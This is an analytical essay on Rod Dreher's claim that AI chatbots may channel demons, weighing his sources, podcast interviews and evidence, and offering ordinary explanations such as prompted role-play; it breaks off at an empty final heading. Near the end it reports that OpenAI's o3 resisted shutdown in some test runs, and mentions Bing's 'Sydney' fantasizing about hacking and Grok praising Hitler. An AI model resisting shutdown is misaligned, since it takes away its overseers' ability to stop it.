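# Rod Dreher's interviews and podcast appearances on AI as an occult danger

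## Dreher, Living in Wonder and the claim about AI before the book tour

Rod Dreher is an American conservative journalist and Eastern Orthodox Christian who thinks that AI chatbots may give demons a way to communicate with people. He means this literally. In traditional Christian belief, demons are real spirits that have minds and hostile intentions but no bodies. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce likely continuations of whatever it receives. Dreher connected chatbots with demons in 2023, in his newsletter and in a magazine interview. In October 2024 he published *Living in Wonder: Finding Mystery and Meaning in a Secular Age* (Zondervan), a book about the supernatural that treats AI as one danger among several, and he went on to discuss the idea on podcasts.

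Dreher came to the subject as a writer on religion, not technology. He grew up Methodist in Louisiana, became a Catholic as a young man and joined the Orthodox Church in 2006. Katelyn Beaty, in Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery*, traces his break with Catholicism to his reporting on the clerical abuse scandal. In *The Benedict Option* (2017) he urged Christians to build communities that could outlast a culture that no longer shares their faith, and in *Live Not by Lies* (2020) he warned of a progressive politics hostile to them. He lives in Budapest and works for the Danube Institute there. His public warnings about demons in software reach many people. Both books were New York Times bestsellers, according to his author note in The European Conservative, and his daily newsletter, Rod Dreher's Diary, had more than 20,000 subscribers when *Living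 in Wonder* came out. The theologian Brad East, in Christianity Today's *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (2024), credits a 2016 interview by Dreher with making JD Vance better known.

### What the book argues

Dreher builds the book on the idea of disenchantment, a term made famous by the German sociologist Max Weber, which Dreher describes as "the evaporation of a sense of the supernatural within the world". He gives a familiar history of this loss, in which medieval philosophers began to separate nature from God, the Reformation emptied holy places and objects of their power, and science, capitalism and industry then led people to treat the world as raw material. Dreher sums up modernity as giving up meaning in exchange for power.

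Historians would dispute parts of this. Sandra Miesel, a medievalist who admires the book, warns in Catholic World Report's *Rediscovering the Enchanted Universe* that Church history is one of Dreher's weaker subjects. A pagan reviewer, in Patheos' *Rod Dreher, Re-enchantment, and Bad Metaphysics*, cites the scholar Jason Josephson-Storm's view that the disenchantment of the West is a myth. But errors about the Middle Ages would not undermine Dreher's claim about AI, which requires only that a great many people now long for contact with something beyond themselves and no longer know which kinds of contact their ancestors thought dangerous.

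Dreher uses "enchantment" to mean the sense that God is present throughout the material world and that things have meaning in themselves. He writes that "God has already enchanted the world" and that people need to learn to see this through prayer, beauty and disciplined attention. He cites his own experience in 2012, when he followed a priest's advice to say the Jesus Prayer (a short Orthodox plea for mercy) five hundred times a day. He credits the prayer with healing his chronic Epstein-Barr infection.

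The middle chapters deal with false enchantment, contact with mystery that people seek outside Christianity. A largely favorable review, *The Old Magic is Still About*, lists four routes: occult practice, psychedelic drugs, digital technology (mainly AI and virtual reality) and aliens. The reviewer adds that Dreher thinks the four intertwine but sees no necessary connection between them. Dreher applies the same rule to all four. People are right to want enchantment, he writes, but if they look for it off the Christian path "they will inevitably be drawn into the demonic." The pagan reviewer on Patheos objects that this turns every neighbor with a different religion into a servant of devils, and says it leads to a new Satanic panic. Anyone who accepts Dreher's rule needs no special evidence about chatbots to conclude that a person who seeks the transcendent through one will be drawn into the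 demonic.

Dreher makes two complaints about technology that are in some tension. One is that it kills wonder. He calls the internet "a vast disenchantment machine", and in *The Paul Kingsnorth Interview, Part I*, a February 2023 interview with the English writer for the book, he said that the more control people gain over nature and their own lives, "the less mysterious and enchanted the world is to us." The other complaint is that technology offers a counterfeit wonder. According to Miesel, the book describes AI as fabricating alternative selves, supplying companions more agreeable than human ones and promising a kind of electronic immortality. The two complaints are compatible if technology first deprives people of real wonder and then offers them the imitation. Plenty of atheists would agree with the first complaint, though, and only the second leads toward the idea that demons are involved.

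### From spirits to chatbots

Put in order, the case about AI runs like this:

1. Non-human intelligences exist, meaning minds that are neither human nor animal.
2. Some of them are hostile to us.
3. They want human attention, and a person has to let them in.
4. A machine that answers questions can serve as their channel.

Dreher already believed that such minds exist, as does any Christian who takes angels and demons literally, but he borrowed the idea that people who report UFOs may be meeting the same beings. His main source is Diana Walsh Pasulka, a Catholic and a professor of religious studies at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. In *UFOs and Aliens Are (Probably) Not What You Think*, an interview in The European Conservative from the autumn of 2023, she told Dreher that she came to the subject while researching the history of Purgatory, when she kept finding old reports of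 orbs and discs in the sky. Witnesses often took them for souls in need of prayer. Later, at a UFO conference, she heard people describe much the same experiences. She concluded that the phenomenon recurs across the centuries and that people in each age describe it in their own terms.

Pasulka was more careful than her interviewer. Dreher said that most sophisticated researchers doubt that the visitors come from other planets, and asked what they are. She replied that the most sophisticated researchers draw no conclusion about what the phenomenon is, and listed competing guesses: beings already on Earth, beings from another dimension, or somebody else's technology. She also said that much of what people report is "unsavory", and worse. That partly supports Dreher's suspicions, but she did not call the beings demons.

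Dreher relies on other writers for the idea that these beings are hostile. Jacques Vallée, a French astronomer and information scientist, has long compared UFO encounters with older stories about fairies and religious visions, and Miesel says that Dreher extrapolates from ideas Vallée published in 1989. Dreher goes well beyond Vallée, who is not a Christian as far as Dreher knows. Dreher saw significance in the shelf of books on angels and demons in Vallée's apartment, and in Vallée's urging Pasulka to read a collection of essays on Satan. Pasulka explained that Vallée had recommended it as a model of how to study such things without sensationalism. The openly demonic reading comes from Seraphim Rose, an American Orthodox priest and monk who died in 1982, and from Evangelicals who were saying the same thing before the end of the twentieth century. Beaty writes in Religion News Service that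 Dreher concludes from these sources that the beings are malicious and want to enslave and destroy humanity. He also expects them to play a part in a new high-tech religion, a deception he later predicted on air. East, who readily believes in miracles and demons, thinks this is the one subject on which Dreher falters. In Christianity Today, he calls Dreher too confident about aliens and Silicon Valley and "too deferential to insiders".

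The claim about attention and consent is the hardest to attribute to Dreher. He certainly thinks attention has power. In his account of prayer, how we attend to the world outside our heads "determines how real it becomes to us". It is easy to infer from this that a spirit gains a hold on whoever attends to it, and Kingsnorth does so explicitly. Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* quotes him as saying that demonic forces will show themselves through technology because it is the best way "to get our attention." On consent, Dreher writes of Americans "opening themselves to dark enchantment", and Miesel describes his fear that arrogant "techbros" will foolishly summon spirits in search of knowledge. Both phrases imply that somebody has to let the spirits in, but neither states a rule that a demon needs permission.

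Kingsnorth rejects any such rule. He is a former Wiccan who converted to Orthodoxy, and one of the three "prophets" to whom Dreher gives a chapter. In *Rage Against the Machine* in 2023, he cited the journalist Ezra Klein's finding that many AI developers feel a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world, and asked who was being ushered in. He then turned to the Austrian occultist Rudolf Steiner, who lectured in 1919 on the coming incarnation of Ahriman, a spirit of cold calculation, and to David Black, a computer scientist who proposed in 1986 that networked computers would become Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth says he does not accept Steiner's theology, but he keeps the picture of the internet as the nervous system of something coming to life. He writes that people build it by pouring their minds into it, and that nobody has to consent or even know.

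The difference affects how a reader might respond. If a spirit needs an invitation, using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet carries little risk, and the danger lies in asking it who it really is. If Kingsnorth is right, even the spreadsheet work is part of the problem. He therefore recommends abstinence, which for him means no smartphone and no computer at weekends, and for others might mean smashing the phone with a hammer.

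In the 2023 interview Dreher brought up "Simone", Pasulka's name for a venture capitalist and AI expert who figures in her book *Encounters*. He said Simone believes the "aliens" are nonhuman intelligences from outside space-time "who are communicating with us through AI." Pasulka described the belief more vaguely. She said Simone believes in knowledge that lies outside space and time, seeks to expand and has expressed itself through receptive people throughout history. Simone also thinks this is wonderful, and compares AI to the French Revolution because it finally puts learning in the hands of the 99 percent. Dreher, who found the chapter the most unnerving in the book, kept the idea of contact through AI but treated it as a danger. Simone's story gave him a well-placed person's belief in such contact but no evidence of it.

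Dreher hedges when he speaks for himself. In his newsletter in June 2025, he compared AI to the severed head in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*. Scientists in the novel consult the head as an oracle, and demons speak through it. "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part," Dreher wrote. Andrew Brown's Church Times article *Are there really demons in the machine?* (2025) quotes the passage.

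Other conservatives had similar ideas before *Living in Wonder* appeared. In June, John Daniel Davidson (2024) suggested in *Hell Is Empty and All the Bots Are Here*, an excerpt from his book *Pagan America*, that AI might be "a portal through which a mind, or something like a mind," could pass. He drew on Kingsnorth and mentioned chatbots that had called themselves fallen angels.

### The boy and the demon

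Dreher had already written about one such chatbot. In his newsletter in 2023, he described a YouTube video in which a father recounted his son's conversation with AI. According to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?*, the son asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit. After some back and forth, it replied that it was a demon, that its father was Satan, and that there was no need to worry because it was a nice demon.

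Davidson tells what looks like the same story in more detail in *Pagan America*, and the theologian Anthony Costello summarizes Davidson's version in Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?*. In it, a thirteen-year-old boy is playing with a chatbot that imitates celebrities. Its replies include claims that no human created it, that its father is a "fallen angel" and "Satan", that it is thousands of years old, and that it likes to talk to people through AI because it has no body. They also include a promise not to lie to the boy, torture him or kill him, and questions pressing him for information about himself. A smiley face follows every sentence. A father would understandably find this horrible.

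An ordinary explanation starts with the boy's question. A language model receives the whole conversation so far and produces a likely next piece of it. Its training text includes horror stories, films, sermons and internet séances, and when a character in that material asks a mysterious voice whether it is a spirit, the voice seldom says no. Once the model has produced a yes, that yes becomes part of the conversation it must continue. The next question (who made you? who is your father?) then has an obvious answer, because demons in Western literature have a well-known lineage. The program doesn't need a belief about what it is to answer this way. If Davidson's details apply, this program existed to play characters. The smiley faces fit too, because a company that sells a chatbot wants it to sound friendly, and the friendly style remains when it plays a demon.

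The best-known strange chatbot conversation of that year can be read the same way. In February 2023 Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked for two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. He prompted it to describe its "shadow self", and it produced fantasies about hacking computers and engineering a virus, then declarations of love. Kingsnorth read the transcript and sensed "some being struggling to be born". Roose attributed the exchange to "earthly, computational forces" and suspected that his questions about dark fantasies had made unhinged answers more likely. Costello, who takes demons seriously, accepts that the boy's prompts may have had the same effect, but notes that we know less about what the boy asked.

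Dreher could reply that explaining how an instrument works does not show that nobody is using it, which is a better argument than his critics may expect. The early Christians thought this about idols. Costello quotes Justin Martyr, who called the statues of the pagan gods "soulless and dead" but connected them with real demons, and Minucius Felix, who wrote that demons lurk beneath statues, steer the flight of birds and direct the casting of lots. The flight of birds and the fall of lots also have ordinary explanations. A spirit that can influence lots could presumably influence a language model, which usually picks each word partly at random.

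This reply undermines the video as evidence. If a demon can work through the normal operation of the program and leave no trace, then a haunted chatbot and an ordinary one would answer the boy's questions in the same way, and we can't tell from his conversation which he had. Someone who already believes that hostile spirits exist and seek us out may find the story plausible, but it gives no one else a reason to believe this. The confession is also poor testimony even on Christian terms, since demons are supposed to be liars.

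The story as RealClearReligion and Davidson tell it includes none of the evidence that would better test the claim. A better test would start with the complete exchange, including any instructions the company gave the chatbot about its character, rather than a father's account of it. Someone could also open a new conversation and ask the same program, just as insistently, whether it was a lighthouse keeper who drowned in 1840. If it agreed as readily, the demon would look like just another role. An unprompted claim to be a demon, repeated across many neutral conversations, would be more interesting, though engineers would still look first at the training data and hidden instructions. A reply containing facts that neither the boy nor the program could have had would be more interesting still.

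### Where the Ouija board came from

A Ouija board is a lettered board with a movable pointer, which people use to put questions to spirits. Dreher's comparison of AI to "a high-tech Ouija board" goes back at least to his interview with Pasulka, which ran shortly before her book *Encounters* was released on November 7, 2023. He may well have used it earlier, given how much he writes. In the interview, he described Simone's belief that intelligences speak through AI, then asked Pasulka whether AI could be like such a board. She explained Simone's views but didn't address the comparison, so the phrase seems to be Dreher's own gloss on Simone's belief.

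The Ouija board comparison suits Dreher's purposes. The board is only cardboard, so he need not claim that the machine is alive. It does nothing until somebody asks it something, so the comparison includes an element of invitation that Kingsnorth's picture lacks. Many Christians have also heard since childhood that they should leave Ouija boards alone. But the comparison also supports the skeptic's case, because psychologists have a well-tested explanation that the sitters move the pointer themselves, with small muscle movements they are not aware of making. The boy who asked a chatbot whether it was a spirit may similarly have steered its answer without realizing it.

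Dreher had raised the Ouija board comparison with Pasulka as a question, but *Demons and ChatGPT*, an essay in First Things, later quoted it as his description of how people treat chatbots. Kingsnorth also came to use a version of it. Two years after Dreher's exchange with Pasulka, the show notes for The Russell Moore Show's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025) described the whole internet as a giant Ouija board.

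## What Dreher said on friendly shows, October to December 2024

After *Living in Wonder* came out on October 22, 2024, Dreher promoted it mostly to Christian and conservative hosts and said little to them about AI. Jonathan Pageau's episode *Living in Wonder* (2024), which runs about an hour, has one short chapter on the subject. The transcripts of Beeson Divinity School's *Episode #707 Rod Dreher* and the C.S. Lewis Institute's *Living in Wonder* don't mention it, and neither do a Deseret News profile and the first part of Lincoln Brown's interview for the conservative site PJ Media. Dreher did repeatedly tell these audiences that spirits are real, that some are hostile and that people are letting them in, all of which a listener needs to believe before taking seriously the idea of a demon in a chatbot.

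The hosts mostly emphasized the occult when advertising their interviews with Dreher. Dual Citizens called its episode *Woke Has Given Way To The Occult* (2024), and the full title of Speak Life's *Rod Dreher* includes "We Must Exorcise the West". The notes for Catholic Herald's *Re-enchanted Christianity, with Rod Dreher* (2024) stress young people's interest in esoteric religion. Those for The Aaron Renn Show's *ROD DREHER* include the question of whether demons are real, and those for The Washington Stand's *The Call to Wonder* mention a warning against the occult. Dreher had similar priorities, guessing in National Catholic Register's *Rod Dreher* that readers would particularly discuss a former demon-worshipper's advice to clergy.

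A few lines of notes can't cover a whole conversation, so AI may have come up on any of the shows marked "unclear" below.

| Date | Outlet and host | Did AI come up? | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around October 22, 2024 | National Catholic Register | No, though transhumanism did | Full text |
| November 6, 2024 | Beeson Divinity School, Doug Sweeney | No | Full transcript |
| November 8, 2024 | Catholic Herald, Gavin Ashenden | Unclear | Audio and notes |
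| November 19, 2024 | Deseret News | Not in the profile | Profile with quotations |
| November 21, 2024 | The Symbolic World, Jonathan Pageau | Yes, for 2 minutes 38 seconds | Recording, notes and chapter marks |
| About late November 2024, released March 28, 2025 | C.S. Lewis Institute, Jana Harmon | No | Full transcript |
| December 6, 2024 | PJ Media, Lincoln Brown | Not in part one | Rough transcript of part one |
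| December 13, 2024 | Dual Citizens, Steve and Dave | Unclear | Audio and notes |
| Undated | The Washington Stand, Joseph Backholm | Unclear | Audio and notes |
| Undated | The Aaron Renn Show, Aaron Renn | Unclear | Audio and notes |
| Undated | Speak Life, Glen Scrivener | Unclear | Audio and notes |

### Two and a half minutes on AI

Pageau is a Canadian icon carver and Orthodox Christian who interprets stories and current events through religious symbolism on his website and YouTube channel, The Symbolic World. His chapter "What's on the horizon? AI" runs from 30:23 to 33:01, which at an ordinary speaking pace is about four hundred words between the two men. They had time to say that AI may be a high-tech Ouija board, but hardly enough to explain how a language model works and why anyone should suspect a spirit of interfering with it.

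Pageau published chapter titles instead of a transcript, so his page gives the subject of the passage but not Dreher's wording. The title places AI "on the horizon", among dangers still to come, but the conversation between a boy and a self-declared demon, which RealClearReligion retold from Dreher's newsletter, had supposedly already happened.

The next chapter, "UFOs and the great religious deception", and another on the spiritual influence of UFOs together run for more than seven and a half minutes, nearly three times as long as the chapter on AI. Dreher had already linked AI and UFOs through Simone, Pasulka's AI investor, so he had a reason to discuss one right after the other. If he made that connection for Pageau, the chapters form one argument, that the supposed aliens send messages through AI. Otherwise, they present AI and UFOs as separate dangers.

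Pageau's list of books mentioned in the episode slightly supports the second reading. It includes Vallée's *Passport to Magonia* and Pasulka's earlier *American Cosmic*, but not *Encounters*, where Simone appears. A host's reading list is weak evidence, though, and Dreher could easily have told Simone's story without naming the book.

### The alien deception

Dreher explained what he means by a religious deception most fully in the National Catholic Register. He said he had not taken UFOs seriously until about a year before, and had laughed at Seraphim Rose's warnings about them when he read them in 2006. Then a Catholic journalist he respects recommended some books, and he was astonished to learn that senior people in the American military and national security world took the phenomenon seriously, and that Silicon Valley's elites widely accepted it as real. He said these people believe in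 beings from other dimensions, and that very few of them think the visitors come from other planets.

Dreher thinks the beings are demons, or at least "demon-adjacent". He expects them to take part in a long-term plan to cause "a great, planet-wide spiritual deception".

Dreher's claim about insiders treats several different beliefs as one. A general can take an unidentified object seriously because it may be a foreign drone, without having any opinion about other dimensions. In 2023, beings from another dimension were only one guess on Pasulka's list, but a year later Dreher was presenting that guess as what the insiders believe.

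Even if he is right about the insiders, an interdimensional being need not be a demon. To argue that these beings are demons, he relied on exorcists and former occultists, and he stressed that the former occultists did not know each other. That would matter if they had reached the idea separately, but strangers can read the same books, including Rose's, and someone who leaves the occult for the church is quite likely to encounter the idea there. Many of the people who consult exorcists already suspect a demon, so exorcists see a skewed sample from which to judge how active demons are.

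The prediction is also very hard to test. It has no date, and Dreher did not tell the Register what would count against it. He would look prescient if strange beings arrived and founded a religion, but their absence would not prove him wrong, because they could still arrive later. If real extraterrestrials arrived, it is difficult to see how they could convince him that they were not demons.

Deseret News reports a milder version of Dreher's claim, from an interview in the week before the presidential election, in which the beings are non-human intelligences, "possibly even demonic". The paper also quotes Frederica Mathewes-Green, an Orthodox author who has known Dreher for thirty years and is fond of him. She says he has a positive disposition, which she finds funny "because he's a catastrophist."

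### The disenchantment machine

Dreher recorded the Beeson interview in Birmingham, Alabama, while launching the book there. In *Finding a Name for the Divine*, Kingsnorth announced a public conversation with him for the launch weekend at Samford University, Beeson's parent institution. Dreher's main complaint about technology on these shows was not about aliens, and he described the internet to Sweeney in much milder terms than Kingsnorth, who pictured a nervous system coming to life.

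Dreher said, citing Augustine, that we become what we love, and that we love what we pay attention to. He argued that the internet makes it hard to pay attention to anything for long, and that people who can't sustain a thought will find it harder to perceive God around them. He therefore called the internet "a great disenchantment machine". He used nearly the same phrase with Jana Harmon on eX-skeptic, her podcast about former atheists and skeptics. He told her that the internet breaks attention "into a thousand million pieces", which makes it harder to hear the still, small voice of God.

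Researchers can check part of this argument. Dreher told Sweeney that he meant it "neurologically" and that studies supported him, although he did not name any. Whether distraction hides God from us is a religious question, but no part of the argument depends on demons. His remedies are also mild, and none requires people to give up their phones. He recommends the Jesus Prayer, poetry and sacred music, and told Harmon's listeners that plenty of the music was on Spotify. He also praised the internet to Sweeney as a resource for self-education.

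The attention argument does not transfer easily to chatbots. A feed of short videos may well fragment a person's attention, but a chatbot that keeps someone talking for two hours, as Bing's did with Kevin Roose, comes closer to concentrating it. To object to that, Dreher needs the other idea he took from Augustine, that we become what we attend to. If that is true, a machine that holds our attention completely could be worse than one that scatters it. He did not take the argument that far with Sweeney or Harmon. Even if he had, it would show only that a chatbot can displace God in someone's life, as a career or a football team can.

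In the National Catholic Register, he came closest to discussing AI when he brought up transhumanism, "the merging of man with machine". He again starts from disenchantment, arguing that people who no longer think spirit pervades matter stop believing that the body has a meaning of its own. He sees the results in abortion, euthanasia and what he calls transgenderism, and regards these as gateways to a merger with machines and the end of humanity as we know it. Many people would reject those comparisons. His fear here is about what humans will do to themselves and doesn't depend on the existence of evil spirits.

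Dreher told Lincoln Brown that people who take psychedelic drugs can make their minds and souls "porous" to dark entities. He urged readers to return to the deep traditions of the church instead of "these false pathways through technology or, you know, the occult or psychedelic drugs." This is closer to the claim about chatbots, because it lists technology alongside two things that he thinks let demons in. He explained how he thinks the drugs do this but not how technology would, and Brown's next question was about the Freemasons.

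### Demons that come when called

Young people's turn to the occult was the most constant theme of the tour, appearing in the Register, Beeson, Deseret, PJ Media and C.S. Lewis Institute interviews. Dreher says the New Atheism is finished and that young people want mystery, which they now look for in witchcraft and paganism because the churches no longer offer it. As evidence, he told Harmon about a 27-year-old Anglican seminarian in Oxford who approached him in 2022 to say that nobody his age cared about atheism any more and that it was "all about the occult." He also told the Register about the shelves of witchcraft books for teenagers in chain bookstores. The shelves suggest that these books have readers, but neither observation shows how many young people practice witchcraft or paganism.

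Dreher told Sweeney he had learned from exorcists that "if you call on the demonic they will come without fail" and will enslave you. God hears prayers too, he said, but answers in his own time. In the C.S. Lewis Institute interview, he attributed the same teaching to one exorcist at the Vatican and added that the demons will make you think you're "really special."

Dreher did not apply this to chatbots on either show, though someone easily could, since a chatbot also responds whenever you use it and may tell you how insightful you are. The comparison wouldn't prove much, because ordinary machines also respond on demand.

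The exorcists' warning does not settle whether a demon needs an invitation. Even if calling a demon always brings one, demons might also come uncalled. Other things Dreher said that autumn suggest a person can let one in by accident. He told the Register that occult books are doorways through which demons can reach young people "who don't understand what they're getting into."

Dreher and Brown also discussed Freemasonry. Brown had risen to the 32nd degree of the Scottish Rite, and later asked an Orthodox priest whether he had brought a curse on himself and his family. The priest told him to stop worrying because he had quit and renounced it. Dreher's own confessor, a trained exorcist named Father Nectarios Trevino, was more cautious. Dreher had never been a Mason, but earlier generations of his family had, so Trevino had him say prayers renouncing Freemasonry "just to be sure".

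The two priests disagreed about how much past involvement matters, and Dreher followed the stricter one. On that view, the boy who asked a chatbot whether it was a spirit might be in danger even though he was only playing. The rule is broad enough to cover a lodge that someone's grandfather joined, so it might also cover a great deal of software. Dreher never said where exposure begins, so it is unclear whether someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is safe.

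Dreher also told a story of his own near the end of the Beeson interview, when Sweeney asked how listeners could pray for him. He said that a wealthy Catholic woman on New York's Upper East Side had become possessed, and that when he visited her and her husband, the demon "manifested in front of me" and terrified him. The husband, whom Dreher described as something like a stockbroker, told him he had learned from the experience that an invisible battle was going on around him whenever he walked down a street in New York. Dreher asked for prayers against demonic attack, and Sweeney promised them.

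This is better evidence than the reports about UFOs, because Dreher says he was in the room. But he did not tell Sweeney what he saw. A doubtful listener would most want to know that, because a strange voice, a convulsion and a chair floating across the room would need quite different explanations. It may have been hard to ask for details during a request for prayer.

In the other story, a priest trained as an exorcist said prayers of deliverance over Dreher for twenty minutes, about two months before the Deseret News profile appeared. Dreher had been depressed after his divorce and had long felt ashamed of disappointing his father. The next morning, he said, a dark cloud that had hung over his whole adult life was gone. He accepts that his depression had ordinary causes but believes the priest's intercession lifted it. A skeptic would say that solemn kindness from a priest he trusted might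 have helped whether or not a demon was involved.

Someone who believes both stories has some reason to take demons seriously. But neither story involves a machine, so they give no reason to think a demon has ever used a computer.

### How he knew it was God

At seventeen, Dreher walked into the cathedral at Chartres, in France, and felt certain that God was real and was calling him. Harmon kindly asked him whether he ever wondered who this God was, and whether that God could be someone else.

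Dreher said that, as a product of his culture, he had assumed that any God who existed must be the Christian one. Another possibility had never occurred to him, though perhaps it would have if he had been "fully, intellectually honest". He said he was glad he had made that assumption, because nobody lives long enough to try every religion while waiting for a revelation.

His answer is honest, but it creates a problem for his warnings. Dreher can't tell true enchantment from false without discernment, the Christian practice of judging whether an experience comes from God, an evil spirit or one's own mind. At Chartres, his upbringing had settled that question before he thought to ask it. The same can happen with a chatbot. Someone who grew up on stories of exorcism may see a demon in a reply that Simone would welcome as wisdom.

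Dreher said he took LSD with his roommate one Saturday night in his first year at college, when he was depressed over a girl. The drug lifted his depression, and he sensed God's presence everywhere. On Monday morning he went to the college bookstore to look for books about God and found one on Kierkegaard. Soon afterward he said the Sinner's Prayer, a short Protestant prayer of conversion, for the first time. He told Harmon that he is ashamed of having taken the drug and that nobody should copy him, because psychedelics open "spiritual portals that should not be opened." But he also thinks the Holy Spirit used it to reach him.

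Dreher's book says that going off the Christian path "inevitably" draws a person into the demonic. By that rule, taking LSD as an unhappy student should have drawn him in, but he came back with a book about Kierkegaard. He could fairly reply that God can make use of anything, and that a man who survives a dangerous experiment shouldn't recommend it. But that would mean the harm isn't inevitable, and if God could use LSD to reach him, it is hard to see why God couldn't use a chatbot.

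Dreher needs a way to judge particular cases. According to the notes for The Washington Stand, he put wisdom ahead of emotion and wanted a faith in which spiritual experiences point back to God. His LSD weekend passes the test of pointing back to God, and so would a chatbot conversation that sent a lonely man back to church, while the boy's "nice demon" would presumably fail. But applying the test takes some thought and often some time. Dreher told Deseret News that anyone who wants to experience God mystically must "disengage the rational brain to a certain extent", and that advice is hard to follow while also working out who is speaking.

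## How interviewers questioned his evidence in late 2024

Christian hosts seldom asked Dreher why he believed the people whose stories fill *Living in Wonder*, but Daniel Oppenheimer did in *American Demons* (2024). He interviewed Dreher by email for the magazine Arc, probably around the start of November. Oppenheimer is a secular liberal who doesn't believe in dark spirits. He had read all of Dreher's books except *Live Not by Lies*, which he had skimmed.

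Oppenheimer introduces Dreher with two descriptions and accepts both. In one, Dreher's suffering leads him to insights that a secular liberal will always miss. In the other, he is "a hot mess" who makes an idol of something (his family, the Catholic Church, Hungary), falls apart when it lets him down, and finds a new one. Oppenheimer often thinks Dreher is absurd and alarmist but never doubts his sincerity, so he has to explain how a sincere person gets things wrong.

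### Which stories he believes

Some of the people in the book sounded grounded to Oppenheimer, others sounded deeply unstable, and Dreher had met a few of them only briefly. Oppenheimer asked how Dreher chose whom to believe, since they couldn't all be right.

Dreher said that deciding which stories to believe was a matter of faith. He found most of his interviewees through people he knew, who vouched for them and judged their stories sound. He left out stories that didn't seem true to him, usually because he thought the tellers had deceived themselves or been deceived, rather than lied. He said he tries to apply principles of discernment, but a lot of it is intuition, and in the end he "had to make a guess." After more than thirty years as a practicing Christian, he thinks he has a good sense for this, but he added, "I'm probably wrong about some of these people."

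Dreher also described a gentle, highly educated friend who believed that God told him every day what to do. Dreher came to think that his friend "unconsciously baptized" whatever he already wanted, and made some big mistakes as a result.

These tests should catch liars and some unstable people, but they are much weaker at catching honest people who are mistaken. A friend who vouches for a witness knows the witness's character, but has usually heard the story only from the witness. Dreher also relies on his own intuition. A doctor's hunches can improve because lab results show which ones were right. Dreher gets no such feedback on miracles, so thirty years of practice may have made him more confident without making him more accurate.

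The witness who mattered most to Dreher was Carlos Sanchez, a Catholic monsignor born in the 1890s. A Baton Rouge newspaper sent Dreher, then in his twenties, to interview Sanchez about his earlier career in art. Sanchez told him that he had lost his faith at college and hidden this from his parents. He said that later, while kneeling for Communion in Guatemala so as not to upset them, he saw light burst from the wafer and heard a voice say, "I have always loved you." A second, similar experience led him to the priesthood. Sanchez wept as he told the story, and Dreher recalled on eX-skeptic that he had thought, "This man saw what he said he saw."

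Sanchez's tears after fifty years are good evidence that he was not making it up, but he would have wept even if the light had existed only in his mind. People can also misremember events they describe honestly. Dreher told eX-skeptic that he was about 23 when he met Sanchez, and told Lincoln Brown (2024) that he was 24 or 25. The difference is trivial, but Dreher was recalling a turning point in his life, and Sanchez was recalling even older events.

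Dreher told Beeson Divinity School's host about another witness, an Englishman behind a shop counter in Jerusalem. The man had come to the country looking for drugs. He said that a mysterious cloud crossed the Jordan, enveloped him in love and healed him. A skeptical reader would want to know whether drugs played a part in the experience.

Dreher said he was stricter about his own experiences, which he questions at first because he thinks accepting a false spiritual experience is riskier than rejecting a true one. That is sensible, but the same caution that makes a person slow to believe in a blessing can make them quick to believe in a curse, because ignoring a demon that may be after them looks like the worse mistake. The prayers against Freemasonry that Dreher said "just to be sure" follow that logic.

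Dreher gave Oppenheimer his best answer unprompted. He had watched the south tower of the World Trade Center fall, and in 2002 and 2003 he was certain the Iraq War was necessary and just. He thought its opponents were fools, cowards or both. He realized only later that he had wanted to see Muslims suffer as New Yorkers had. He says this humiliated him, and he hopes it made him humbler.

He had been convinced about Iraq by "authorities I trusted, and my own conscience." He judges miracle stories in a very similar way, relying on trusted friends who vouch for the witness and on his own intuition. The war's failure was public, which gave him a reason to reconsider. Nothing similar would alert him if he were wrong about Sanchez.

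The Iraq example suggests that a better test is to ask what the listener wants to be true. Dreher applied this test to the friend who received daily instructions from God. If he applied it to himself, he would be most suspicious of the stories that best suited his book.

### The same tests on a chatbot story

A friend of Dreher's could vouch for the father whose son's chatbot said it was a demon. Dreher could talk to the father for an hour and hear nothing false, and the father could produce the complete conversation. He would deserve to pass all these tests, because the boy did ask and the program did answer. But he could still be wrong about where the words came from, because a language model can generate a demon's replies whether or not the family is honest.

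Dreher later reprinted a viral list of alarming AI incidents in *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy*, a newsletter post from early 2026, and told readers that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had confirmed all of it. One item on the list was that Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler. In the same post, Dreher said that AI could be a vector for literal demons, so it was odd for him to rely on a chatbot for confirmation. He was probably using Grok as most people do, to look something up, and it may well have been right.

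Parts of that list are better evidence than a witness's story because they include counts. According to the list, OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs when researchers told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when they left that instruction out. Other researchers can check the result by repeating the test, regardless of who vouches for the first team. The result also fits the ordinary explanation of the boy's conversation, that the words a model receives strongly affect what it does next.

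### An ordinary America in 2054

Oppenheimer asked Dreher to imagine being 87 in an America much like that of 2024, with foolish politics but a stable society and a decent economy. He then added more children, slightly more marriages, fuller churches and less addiction, and asked whether that would show Dreher had been wrong.

Dreher said it would be "fantastic" to learn at the end of his life that he had been too alarmist. This is a concession, since it implies that a calm 2054 would count against him. But he didn't say which beliefs he would give up, and he went on to explain why he doesn't expect that outcome. He cited the historian Edward Watts's *The Final Pagan Generation*, about Roman elites in the fourth century who assumed that the old order would recover. He also described Budapest's parliament, which Hungarians built in the confident years around 1900, before two world wars, the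 Holocaust and four decades of communism.

Both are fair warnings against assuming that good times last, but the Roman example makes Oppenheimer's test less decisive. Dreher said at Beeson that the pagans felt safe because their temples were still open and their festivals continued. If doomed people also see calm around them, Dreher could treat a calm 2054 as more complacency, though he didn't say he would.

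Dreher defended his record by telling Oppenheimer about a pastor from Portland, Oregon, who had thought *The Benedict Option* alarmist but came backstage three years later to call it prophetic. Pastors who still think the book alarmist have less reason to seek him out, so the story is limited evidence that he was right. Dreher also cited the sales of his last two books as a sign that he can sense what people are about to discuss. The sales probably do suggest that, but they don't show that his views on those subjects are correct.

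He then drew a second lesson from Iraq, which was to trust American optimism less. The war's supporters were optimistic about victory, but they were also alarmists who said that a terrible danger was close and that waiting would be reckless. Someone who had believed them might reasonably become slower to believe warnings, including his own.

America's condition in 2054 could not settle whether there are demons in chatbots, because the country could prosper or collapse either way.

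### Surrendering to AI

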